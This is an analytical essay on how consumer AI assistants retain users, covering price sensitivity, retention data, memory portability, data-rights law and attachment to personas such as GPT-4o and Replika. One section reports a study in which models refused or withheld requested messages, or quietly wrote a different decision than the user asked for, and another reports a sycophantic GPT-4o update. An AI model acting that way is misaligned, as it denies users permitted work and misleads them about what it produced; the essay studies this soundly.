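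For example, suppose someone values ChatGPT at $26 a month, Claude at $25, and the pair at $35. The pair is worth $16 less than the sum of the two separate values, so the interaction is minus $16. If each costs $20, they gain $6 from buying ChatGPT alone, gain $5 from buying Claude alone, and lose $5 from buying both, so they choose ChatGPT. If OpenAI raises its price by $2, their gain from ChatGPT falls to $4, and they switch to Claude.

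The estimates suggest that people differ a lot in how much they value AI, but much less in which provider they prefer. The correlation between people's tastes for OpenAI and for Anthropic is 0.89, according to 凤凰网, where 1 would mean that the two tastes always rise and fall together. The price elasticity is about −4.6, so a 10% price rise would cut demand by about 46%. A standard rule for a company that sells one product and ignores future sales sets the most profitable margin at one divided by the size of the elasticity, which is about 22% of the price, or $4.35 on a $20 plan.

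In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools altogether. The total who said they would give up their current plan, 56%, is fairly close to the 64% predicted by the elasticity of −4.6, if that elasticity held for such a large increase. The two numbers come from very different methods, although what people say they would do is only a rough guide.

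Egan and colleagues conclude that, as long as no company pulls far ahead in quality, providers will struggle to charge much above cost and consumers will get most of the benefit. The two-period model suggests a second condition, that users remain as willing to switch as they are now. The estimates reflect the preferences of people early in the market, many of whom have little invested in any one assistant, and the elasticity could fall as they store more in it.

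The estimate also gives a rough idea of what could happen if one company dropped a profitable practice that its rivals kept. If it charged $2 more on a $20 plan to make up the lost income, it could lose nearly half its paying customers, unless they valued being rid of the practice.

### How long a customer lasts

Annual retention is easier to picture as a half-life, the time until half of a group of new customers has left. If the same proportion leave every month, the formula is:

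half-life in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ −ln(annual retention)

Retention of 20% means a monthly loss of about 12.5% and a half-life of 5.2 months, while 45% means a monthly loss of about 6.4% and a half-life of 10.4 months. For comparison, the 70% figure for Netflix and Spotify gives a half-life of about 23 months.

These half-lives are rough because customers don't leave at a constant rate. OpenAI has only 77% of its new customers after one month, whereas a constant loss of 6.4% a month would leave it with 94%. Half of Anthropic's new customers leave within three months, although its annual figure implies a half-life of about seven. Customers who stay past the first few months tend to stay much longer. Between the sixth month and the twelfth, OpenAI loses only about 3.3% of its remaining customers a month, a half-life of nearly 21 months.

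OpenAI's retention curve would have much the same shape even if customers did not become more attached the longer they used the product, so its shape alone does not show lock-in. Suppose 35% of new customers are only trying the service out, and 60% of those remaining in this group leave each month. The other 65% are regulars, who leave at 3% a month. The average rate of leaving then falls only because the people who were trying the service out have gone. After 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, 77%, 62%, 54% and 45% of all customers would still be subscribed, which is very close to OpenAI's actual figures.

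Distinguishing between the two explanations would require data on individual users. For example, researchers could compare people who used an assistant equally often in their first month but later stored different amounts of information in it. If switching costs were growing, those who had stored more should be less likely to switch when a rival releases a new model.

### Why other figures show more loyal customers

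Some sources report much higher retention than the card data, in which 20–25% of Google's customers remained after a year. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services*, an older report put retention at 60% for Gemini Advanced, then Google's paid plan, and higher for ChatGPT Plus.

Much of such a gap can come from when the count starts and how long it runs. A service that loses customers at a constant rate and keeps 22% after a year would have kept 60% after about four months. The starting point matters almost as much. Einav and colleagues treated each subscriber's first month as a trial period and left it out, because so many people cancel straight after it. Doing the same for OpenAI would raise its retention figure from 45% to 58%. Starting with customers who have already stayed for six months would raise it to about 67% over the following year,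 if they kept leaving at the same rate. Kitson puts retention among established customers of assistants at roughly 70% to 90%, though possibly over a different length of time.

Missed cancellations also inflate measured retention. Some market researchers track subscriptions through receipts in people's email. A cancellation may produce no email, and neither does a yearly plan between payments, so an analyst who assumes that customers without new receipts are still subscribed will count some who have left. If true retention is 45% and the data miss one cancellation in five, measured retention will be 56%. Card data can instead make retention look too low. Faisal notes that card data may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, so a customer who switches to paying that way could appear to have cancelled.

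*Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the bank PNC's finding that the average AI subscription lasts seven months. This finding fits OpenAI's 45% annual retention better than it seems to. Spread evenly over the year, that retention means losing 6.4% of customers a month, so customers should stay for about 15 months on average. But the number of paying households in PNC's data had grown by about 155% in a year, so most subscriptions were new. With that much growth and OpenAI's retention, the average age of a running subscription would be almost exactly seven months.

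### Using several assistants at once

Estimates of how many people use more than one assistant vary even more widely. Awan and colleagues surveyed users in late 2025, and of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. By contrast, *State of Consumer AI 2025*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider. Only 9% of paying consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor.

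The survey recruited people mainly through online technology forums, and nearly 80% of them used AI every day, so they are hardly typical. It also covered six months of use, so someone who uses ChatGPT all week and tries Gemini twice in the spring counts as using two assistants, though a weekly count would rarely include the second. Most people probably have one main assistant and use others occasionally. In Fortune's report on the card study, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), the lawyer Jonathan Gropper compares advanced users to a mechanic with several screwdrivers. That may describe the survey's respondents well, but not the average subscriber.

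Awan and colleagues go too far in inferring from their results that switching costs are negligible, because someone can use three assistants and still find it hard to give up the one that holds most of their work. But people who already have an account with another assistant and know how to use it can leave more easily than people who don't, so even occasional use of a second assistant weakens provider lock-in.

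One result from the same survey seems to be evidence for lock-in. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that the first assistant sets people's expectations. That is possible, but many people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it have presumably stopped using it, so they weren't asked to rate it. Their absence would create a gap in the ratings even if the first assistant had no lasting influence.

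### Users the data leave out

The card study covers only people who pay for their own subscriptions, and most people use assistants for free. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public (2026) that subscribers will always be a minority. Free users have no bill to prompt them to reconsider, and they can start using a rival without giving anything up. They may find it easier than subscribers to leave but have less reason to think about it. Default settings could therefore affect their choice more than switching costs do.

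Businesses are missing too, which affects some providers more than others. Egan and colleagues note that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but only about 20% of Anthropic's. A company that changes assistants may have to retrain its staff, repeat its security checks and rebuild any software that depends on the old provider. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) find that a growing share of firms use several models, but that most firms still concentrate on one. They think that firms are experimenting with the others and don't rely on them over the long term. Business software companies generally keep their customers well. Lisa cites a median of 91% of revenue retained each year, although losing a small customer barely affects a figure based on revenue.

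The largest gap may be users with long-running agents, which carry out tasks over days or weeks. Someone's agent might monitor their inbox, reorder supplies and handle a dispute with an insurer. To switch, they would have to grant a new agent the same permissions, set up its routines, and hand over unfinished work without losing track of it. Moving 20 such arrangements at half an hour each would take ten hours, or $100 of time at $10 an hour. A rival worth $5 a month more would have to keep that advantage for 20 months to make up for the move, compared with six months in the earlier example.

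Lisa reports that Google began linking Gemini to users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history in January 2026. The card records end in April 2026, so they provide little evidence of whether this linking keeps users from leaving. Google had the lowest annual retention of the four providers, but nobody in the data had used the linked version for even half a year.

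## Memory and the cost of starting again

Switching assistants takes time, much of it spent giving the new one information that the old one already had. The time needed can grow with use, because an assistant with memory keeps storing more. How strongly this ties users to one company depends on how much of the stored information they can take with them.

### What an assistant accumulates

Chatting with an assistant doesn't change the model behind it. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, describe a system with memory as one that reads selected notes. When a user sends a message, software picks out what seems relevant from the material stored about them and passes it to the model along with the message. Memory is therefore mostly text stored outside the model, which a rival's model could in principle read too.

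OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what ChatGPT can draw on, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to export chats from ChatGPT and Claude. Agents also have permissions to act for the user.

| What builds up | How the assistant uses it | What the user can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Searches them for relevant passages | A file of past conversations |
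| Saved facts and instructions | Adds them to requests where they matter | The text, by copying it or asking for a list |
| Inferred profile | Keeps a running summary drawn from many chats | A summary, which may be incomplete |
| Files and projects | Reads them when they bear on a request | The original files, but the user has to set up the projects again |
| Permissions and standing tasks | Works inside email, calendars and websites | The instructions, but not the access |

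ChatGPT's memory has shifted towards forms that are harder to copy. As OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes, it began in April 2024 as a list of facts that ChatGPT saved mostly when the user told it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and writes notes automatically. In June 2026 it rebuilt the system around that process, partly because the old lists went out of date. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July is wrong by August, so the new system rewrites it in the past tense.

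*ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the profile can include things the user never typed. Users can read and correct a summary of it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary leaves some details out. Someone who copies the summary can't tell what is missing.

Permissions hardly transfer. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, ChatGPT's agent has been able to stay signed in to some websites between tasks. Users can also share a scheduled task with another person, who gets the instructions but has to connect their own apps. Someone moving the task to a rival assistant would presumably have to reconnect their apps too. This is good for security, because a login that anyone could copy along with the instructions would be dangerous.

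### Ten hours or one

Suppose rebuilding all this with a new assistant takes 10 hours, and the user values an hour at $20. Moving then costs $200. If the rival is worth $15 a month more to them, the move pays for itself after about 13 months. An import tool that cuts the work to one hour lowers the cost to $20, and the move pays for itself in 40 days.

The difference matters because leads are short. If this one lasts five months, as in the earlier example, it is worth $75, which justifies spending one hour on moving but not 10. The break-even point is 3 hours 45 minutes, so even a fairly poor import tool could change the decision.

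If the user also has ten standing tasks that each take half an hour to set up again, the move takes six hours and costs $120 even with the import tool. The rival's advantage would take eight months to repay that. An import tool for memory helps much less when someone relies heavily on agents.

Ten hours is an assumption, and for many people it is surely too high. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* points out that assistants work well without remembering anything. A new assistant also learns about the user through ordinary use, so someone who already uses more than one may never have to rebuild that memory deliberately.

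### Does memory keep gaining value?

If old facts go out of date, an assistant's stock of useful facts about a user eventually levels off. Suppose it collects 20 useful facts a month, and each month a tenth of its stock stops being true or relevant. The stock climbs towards a ceiling of 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200. It reaches about 144 after one year and 184 after two, so a user who leaves after two years loses only about a quarter more than one who leaves after one. If only 2% goes out of date each month, the ceiling is 1,000, and the stock is still growing fast after two years, having risen from 215 to 384 in the second.

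There is little evidence on which is closer to the truth. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts about a user, and Aesop Academy (2026) reports that the score rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one. That rise reflects better software and isn't evidence on whether a third year of history adds anything to the first two. A direct test would be to give the same assistant a user's last three months of history, then the last year, then everything, and have the user rate the answers without knowing how much history each one used.

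The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that lasting advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time. But in *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024), the Data Transfer Initiative, which works with companies on moving personal data between services, wrote that differences between models probably shape a user's experience far more than personal data does. At the time, ChatGPT's memory was only a list of saved facts, so this may be less true now.

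For ordinary chat, the value of memory probably levels off fairly early. A few dozen facts about someone's job, family, diet and preferred style of answer cover most requests, and a new assistant can learn those in weeks. But for a large project such as a book or a building, a two-year record of decisions may be useful precisely because it is long. Standing tasks also keep their value for as long as the user needs them.

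### The import tools of 2026

Anthropic's memory import tool works by copy and paste. *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for the user to give their old assistant, requesting a list of everything it has stored about them, including instructions, personal details, projects and corrections, word for word where possible. The user pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the key points and saves them as separate entries. Users can also export their memories from Claude by asking it to write them out verbatim.

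Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says importing memory takes under a minute, but Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that it doesn't always work. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, because Anthropic designed its memory mainly for work.

Google followed on 26 March 2026 with two tools, introduced in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). One uses the same copy-and-paste method. The other imports a ZIP file of the user's whole chat history, which they can search and continue in Gemini. The user has to request the file from the old provider, and the process can take up to a day. Gemini accepts up to five files a day, each up to 5 GB. According to Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini Tools To Import AI Memories and Chat History*, the tools transfer only text, not images, files or attachments. They don't work with business or school accounts,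 and Google may use imported chats to train its models.

Moving memory by copy and paste relies on the old assistant to list what it remembers, and that list may be condensed, incomplete or partly invented. Anthropic's prompt includes a request to confirm that the list is complete, but the confirmation could also be wrong. The chat file is a fuller record, but it doesn't include the old assistant's conclusions, so the new assistant has to draw its own.

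*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Meta was also accepting chat files from other services. It also describes Selective Memory, a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, for users who may not want to give a new company everything they told the old one. The program runs on the user's own computer, reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude, and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those that mention health or money. The user decides what to keep or black out and gets a clean file to upload. For now, users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration to prompt the big companies to act.

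### Why smaller companies make it easy to arrive

Suppose a leader has 60 million users and a challenger has 20 million, and easier switching leads 5% of each company's users to move to the other. The leader loses 3 million users and gains 1 million, while the challenger does the reverse. If both had 40 million, neither would have a net gain or loss. Easier switching can therefore help the smaller company at the larger one's expense, even if their assistants are equally good.

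This fits what happened in March, when Google was behind. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* put ChatGPT at 900 million users a week and Gemini at 750 million a month. OpenAI has shown less interest in portable memory. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) calls progress across the industry "inconsistent and very incomplete", and notes that a suggestion about portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum drew little interest. But OpenAI lets users download their chats, and Google's import tool depends on those downloads.

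A leader might also gain from portability. Some people will only put their work into an assistant if they know they can get it out again, and rivals' users could switch to the leader more easily too. But these gains are speculative, and the leader would risk losing users it already has.

Google also runs Gmail, Photos and Search, which Gemini can draw on with the user's permission. Someone who moves their ChatGPT history to Gemini adds it to a store of data that no other assistant company has. Google can therefore make it easy to switch to Gemini without making it much easier to leave. As Gemini catches up with ChatGPT, Google has less reason to promote switching, though it was still advertising the import tools in *ICYMI* (2026), a post from 19 November.

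### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, to have it sent directly to another company. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that this right covers what users typed and what the service observed about them, but not what it inferred or generated. The right clearly covers the user's side of a chat log, but probably not the inferred profile, the part OpenAI has been building up.

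The GDPR's separate right of access lets people see the personal data a company holds on them, generally including inferences about them. The company can supply this copy in a form that is easier to read than to reuse. That used to be a serious limitation, but a language model can read almost any format. In *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025), the Data Transfer Initiative argues that AI services can import data without first agreeing on a shared format. If so, the right of access comes close to letting people move their profiles to another service.

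Direct transfer between companies mostly still doesn't work, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). A company normally has a month to answer a GDPR request, whereas many telephone regulators require operators to move a customer's number within a day. The GDPR also doesn't require the new company to accept the data. Google launched its import tools everywhere except the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, then added the UK later, according to its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Google's instructions still exclude the EEA and Switzerland, so people in the EU can't use its tool to move their chats from ChatGPT to Gemini, even though they have a legal right to take them out of ChatGPT.

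The EU's Digital Markets Act requires continuous, real-time portability of both the data users provide and the data their activity generates. It binds only very large services that the European Commission has individually designated. Virtual assistants are an eligible type of service, so ChatGPT or Gemini could be designated. The EU's newer Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers and take the data their use has generated. It is aimed mainly at cloud computing for businesses, and it is unclear how far it applies to consumer chatbots.

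In September 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative was still expecting rules written for AI agents. It thinks they would be fairly practical because one company usually supplies both the model and the software around it, so a regulator knows whom to hold responsible. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful, arguing that current portability law still serves the companies holding the data more than the people the data describes.

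### When an assistant holds users to what they used to want

A user's history with a single assistant can also make it hard to change direction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six models on a story about an executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. Each model discussed the decision for ten rounds with a simulated executive, who stood by it, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason, and asked for either an email offering Alex the job back or an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

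In a second test, a founder talked through the problems of taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board.

| Model | Wrote the message about Alex (of 45) | Of those, made changes nobody asked for | Email to the board: as asked / different decision / withheld (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
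| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The earlier conversation clearly caused the models' resistance to writing the messages about Alex. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no history, they wrote all 130 messages. With the history, Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first, while Kimi tended to refuse outright. DeepSeek nearly always wrote the message but often added an apology. In the board test, the models wrote an email in only 45 of the 90 runs, and 36 of those emails announced a pause or delay even though the founder had decided to stay private.

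Yang then tried these reactions on 360 people in a simulated investment, using a scripted assistant instead of a live model. All of them decided to pull out and asked for a letter cancelling their investment. When the assistant wrote that letter, 53 of 60 people sent it. Another 60 got a letter that only suspended the investment, with no warning of the change, and 45 sent it. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The 60 people given the suspension letter were no more likely than the first group to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

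Many of these people hadn't firmly decided, since 26 of the 60 who got the right letter also said afterwards that they would rather suspend. An assistant may help its user by asking "are you sure?" after an unexplained reversal, but not by quietly changing the letter. Yang's models also worked from one long conversation, and nobody has tested whether memory stored across separate chats has the same effect. If it does, portability won't help and could make things worse, because an imported profile would carry over the old assumptions. Someone who wants to change direction may be better off starting again with an empty memory.

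### Portable memory could still become universal

Memory alone creates only modest provider lock-in for people who mainly chat. They can move the most useful facts to another assistant in minutes, and the low retention figures suggest that memory hasn't kept most users paying. Lock-in is stronger for people with large projects or many standing tasks, and it will probably increase as agents take on more work, unless companies or regulators find a safe way to transfer permissions.

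Feature lock-in is more likely, and import tools may contribute to it. An assistant without memory cannot store an imported profile, so as memories become easier to move, an assistant needs memory more to compete for users. Gemini's memory is on by default, Anthropic offers memory imports on its free plan, and OpenAI planned to extend its new memory system to free users within weeks of launching it.

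Companies can still easily change how memory works. They could let users write the notes themselves, leave memory off until someone asks for it, or show everything the assistant has inferred. OpenAI still lets some users go back to the old list of saved facts, and it turns the new system off by default in its healthcare version. Changes will be harder once agents and other features depend on a detailed profile that updates itself.

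Common formats could also settle some of these questions early. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* includes one for exported conversations. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), in *Memory Belongs to the User*, propose another for memory, and complain that users currently cannot prove that a company has deleted what it stored about them. A format could label each item as something the user said or something the assistant guessed, and could include a record of deletions. Those fields would be much easier to include in the first version than to add after every assistant has built its memory without them.

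## Persona, attachment and what people come to expect

Importing a user's memories into a new assistant doesn't make it behave like the old one. An assistant's persona comes from its training and instructions, so users can't take it with them, and the company that makes the assistant can change it at any time. The persona could still become hard to change if users grow attached to it, the public comes to expect it, or new models pick it up from old ones during training.

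### Changing GPT-4o after three days and after fifteen months

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of the model, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who was writing about one that went wrong. That update, released on 25 April, made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling it back on 28 April (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025), and free users had the earlier version back by the next day (The Decoder, 2025).

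OpenAI blamed its training process, which had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. The mistake was easy to undo because OpenAI still had the previous version and nobody had used the new one for more than a few days.

Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed the older model for most users. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from nine days that month. One user, who called their assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

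Lai found relatively few posts about moving to another company's assistant. For someone who believes their companion is GPT-4o itself, no rival can offer a replacement. Such users are attached to one model, so they are tied to the company only as long as it keeps that model running.

Some of the anger was about having no choice. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai calls this suggestive because so few posts used such language. It suggests that OpenAI could have avoided part of the protest by keeping the old model, which it soon restored, in the menu.

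OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how common attachment was, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. If one user in twelve paid, as in October 2026, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of those who paid. Wu also notes that, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had selected. People who wanted GPT-4o for comfort could no longer count on getting it.

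The second protest was larger than the first, but it failed. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, peaking around the February retirement, and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement, though a post could count under two headings. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement about capability. Wu's figures suggest a mixture of the two, at least among people committed enough to post under a campaign hashtag about ten times each on average.

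Changing GPT-4o therefore didn't become steadily harder. It was easy when a new version had been out for three days. After fifteen months, the disruption was too great for OpenAI to accept all at once. Six months later, OpenAI could accept it because most people had moved to newer models. A company can evidently weaken this sort of lock-in by changing the default first and removing the old version later.

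The protesters' attachment to the model helped preserve some of its manner, though it didn't prevent the model's retirement. OpenAI said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more personality and with controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

### What Replika's users lost

Something similar had happened to Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for everyone. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

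*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60, though many of the "positive" posts joked about the companions' odd behaviour or reminisced about how they used to be. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts mentioning refunds from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

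The Replika users studied were unusually devoted customers. In a survey of 101 users recruited from Replika forums, respondents rated their relationship with Replika above their relationship with a close friend, but below that with a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn different things if they lost them forever. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

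De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, most of whom thought of their companion as a friend. Some imagined an update that changed nothing, and others imagined one that made the companion cold and uninterested. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 for the update that changed nothing and 51 for the one that made the companion cold. When the company also offered to bring the old companion back, the average fell only to 39.

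Even an improvement can cause some sense of loss. In a similar experiment with 302 people, those whose imagined companion got better at understanding language scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those whose companion stayed the same. A company with attached users may therefore hesitate to change a persona, even for the better. But the participants only imagined these updates, and people may adjust to a real one faster than they expect.

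Replika restored erotic roleplay on 24 March 2023, but only for people who had signed up before 1 February. New customers got the new persona. A company that does this only has to support the old persona until its existing users leave. If they leave at 3% a month, the rate assumed earlier for regular ChatGPT subscribers, half will have gone in a little under two years. Strongly attached users probably leave more slowly, and running the old version costs money in the meantime, but fewer people will be using it each month.

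### Coming across comfort by accident

Replika's customers had chosen a companion, but Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that most people who get emotional support from AI come across it while doing something else. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is addressed to, and get a sympathetic reply. The next time they are upset, they may go to the assistant first. A representative American survey found that about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

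Their best evidence is a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| What participants talked about | Change in preference for AI | Change in preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | +11.6% | −10.3% |
| Anything they liked | +9.5% | −5.4% |
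| Assigned topics that weren't personal | Little change | Little change |

The participants who could talk about anything are the best test of the argument, because nobody had told them to confide in the assistant. Their stated preferences still shifted, but that doesn't show a change in whom they actually call after a bad day. The trial also can't show whether the shift lasted beyond the four weeks.

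If it does last, it will tie people to AI support in general more than to ChatGPT, since any warm assistant could provide that support. That would make warmth harder to remove across the industry. A company that made its assistant more reserved would disappoint many people who had never thought of it as a companion, and a company that earns money from the time people spend chatting would have even less reason to try.

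### What users will give up for style

How much a company loses by changing its assistant's manner also depends on how much ordinary users care about it. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, uses votes from LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and pick the better one. The estimates rest on about 85,000 observations covering 70 models. Caoui treats the value of an answer as a sum:

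value = style of the answer + capability of the model + the model's other qualities + chance

Style covers tone, readability, length, and formatting such as lists and tables. How much each feature matters varies by person and by request.

By this measure, the value users got from the available models rose by 38% between July 2024 and July 2025 if they picked the best model for every request, and by 54% if they stuck to one company. To see how much of this came from style, Caoui gave the 2025 models the average style of the 2024 ones and recalculated. Better capability accounted for 58% to 61% of the gain, and style for the rest. Style's share was about 30% for coding but 44% to 47% for practical advice. The total gain was worth $37 to $53 a month per user, including roughly $15 to $22 from style. These amounts depend on an earlier survey's estimate that using such models was worth $98 a month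 in 2024.

Persona is only one part of style as Caoui defines it, and tone matters less than the totals for style might suggest. In the version of the model that lets tastes vary with the request, a negative tone makes an answer less appealing by about as much as a 10-percentage-point drop in the AI model's benchmark scores. A positive tone helps only as much as a 1.6-point rise. The estimated spread of tastes implies that, for a typical request, about 55% of users prefer a positive tone to a neutral one, while the other 45% prefer neutral.

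Several personas can survive when tastes are this divided. In Arthur's model, strong differences in taste delay or prevent lock-in. The industry also doesn't seem to be converging on one style. Caoui finds that OpenAI's models became easier to read over time, while Anthropic's became more complex. OpenAI's and Google's models also became more assertive, while Anthropic's changed little in this respect.

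Votes on LMArena are quick reactions, mostly to a single answer. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were also quick reactions, which led it to a model that users soon disliked. The estimates may therefore exaggerate how much people want to be pleased. They also leave out switching costs and anything that grows over months of use, such as the attachment that GPT-4o's users described.

### Could expectations settle in more than one way?

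Even people who feel no attachment to an assistant have some idea of how one should behave. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, argue that these ideas are not yet firm and that the assistants people use early on will shape them. Users might come to expect ethical commitments and be horrified when an assistant helps with something wrong. Or they might come to see assistants as pure instruments and find it natural for them to help with anything legal, however questionable. Companies would build what people expected, so either outcome could sustain itself.

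Suppose a company loses one in ten of the users whose expectations its assistant disappoints. If 80% of users expect an obedient assistant and the rest expect one with ethical commitments, the company loses 8% of its users by offering ethical commitments and 2% by offering obedience. Every company then has a reason to offer obedience, and people who only ever meet obedient assistants come to expect them. If 80% had started out expecting ethical commitments, the industry would move the other way for the same reason.

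This works only if people's expectations depend on the assistants they have used. If 80% of people would want an obedient assistant regardless of what they had used before, the industry would end up with obedient assistants from any starting point.

MacAskill and Davidson's main counterargument to their own position is close to that second case. Companies compete for profit, satisfied users and public approval, which may push them all towards the most helpful assistant, perhaps a flattering one, or towards one that each user can adjust. Users' instructions also limit how much character matters. When a task has one correct answer, character can do little to change the result, and someone set on doing wrong can ignore the assistant's objections, divide the task into harmless-looking pieces, or retrain the model. Early choices about character would then have little lasting effect.

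They reply that these pressures still leave companies a lot of room. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ in meaningful ways. If AI advances very quickly, the market may not have time to weed out choices that make only a small difference to profit. People often don't know exactly what they want, so someone who asks how to vote might be happy with many kinds of answer. And some situations, such as a constitutional crisis, are so rare that customers put almost no pressure on how an assistant handles them.

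Most of these replies show that companies have a real choice, but not that the choice will last. A company that can pick almost any persona this year may be just as free to pick another next year. The argument for lock-in depends on what people come to expect, and on regulation that follows from those expectations. MacAskill and Davidson think choices about regulation are even more clearly path dependent, and California has already passed a law on companion chatbots.

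They also expect governments to make demands once AI becomes powerful enough to threaten them, and they would prefer companies to settle these questions with a broad coalition in advance. Ideally, outsiders could verify that each company's assistants followed the agreed rules. This might prevent a dangerous scramble later, but it would also deliberately create lock-in, because no company could change the rules alone once several governments relied on them.

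An experiment could help show whether early choices last or fade. Researchers could take people who have never used an assistant and give each of them one of two equally capable assistants for six months. One would raise ethical objections and sometimes refuse, and the other would help with anything legal. Afterwards, everyone would choose freely between the two. Each group should lean towards the assistant it had if experience forms expectations, but both groups should choose in about the same proportions if early choices fade. The trial that Shi and colleagues describe suggests that a month of use can shift some preferences, but it didn't test this one.

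Market evidence would be harder to interpret. If every company moved to the same persona, users might always have wanted it, or they might have learned to expect it. It would be more informative if companies in countries that began with different assistants kept offering different personas for years, even with the same models available everywhere.

Expectations seem more likely to lock in an assistant's rules about what it will help with than how warm it is. Each user can choose how warm the assistant is, as ChatGPT now allows, without affecting anyone else. But whether an assistant will help someone deceive a business partner also affects the partner, so companies and governments are less likely to leave that choice to the user.

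### What later models take from earlier ones

Training could also carry a persona from one model to the next without anyone asking for it. Models now start by learning from text that includes a lot written by AI assistants. Companies then train them to act as assistants, using example answers that may come from an earlier model and ratings from people who may reward the manner they are used to. Companies also write down how the assistant should behave, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution, and can use the same document for successive models.

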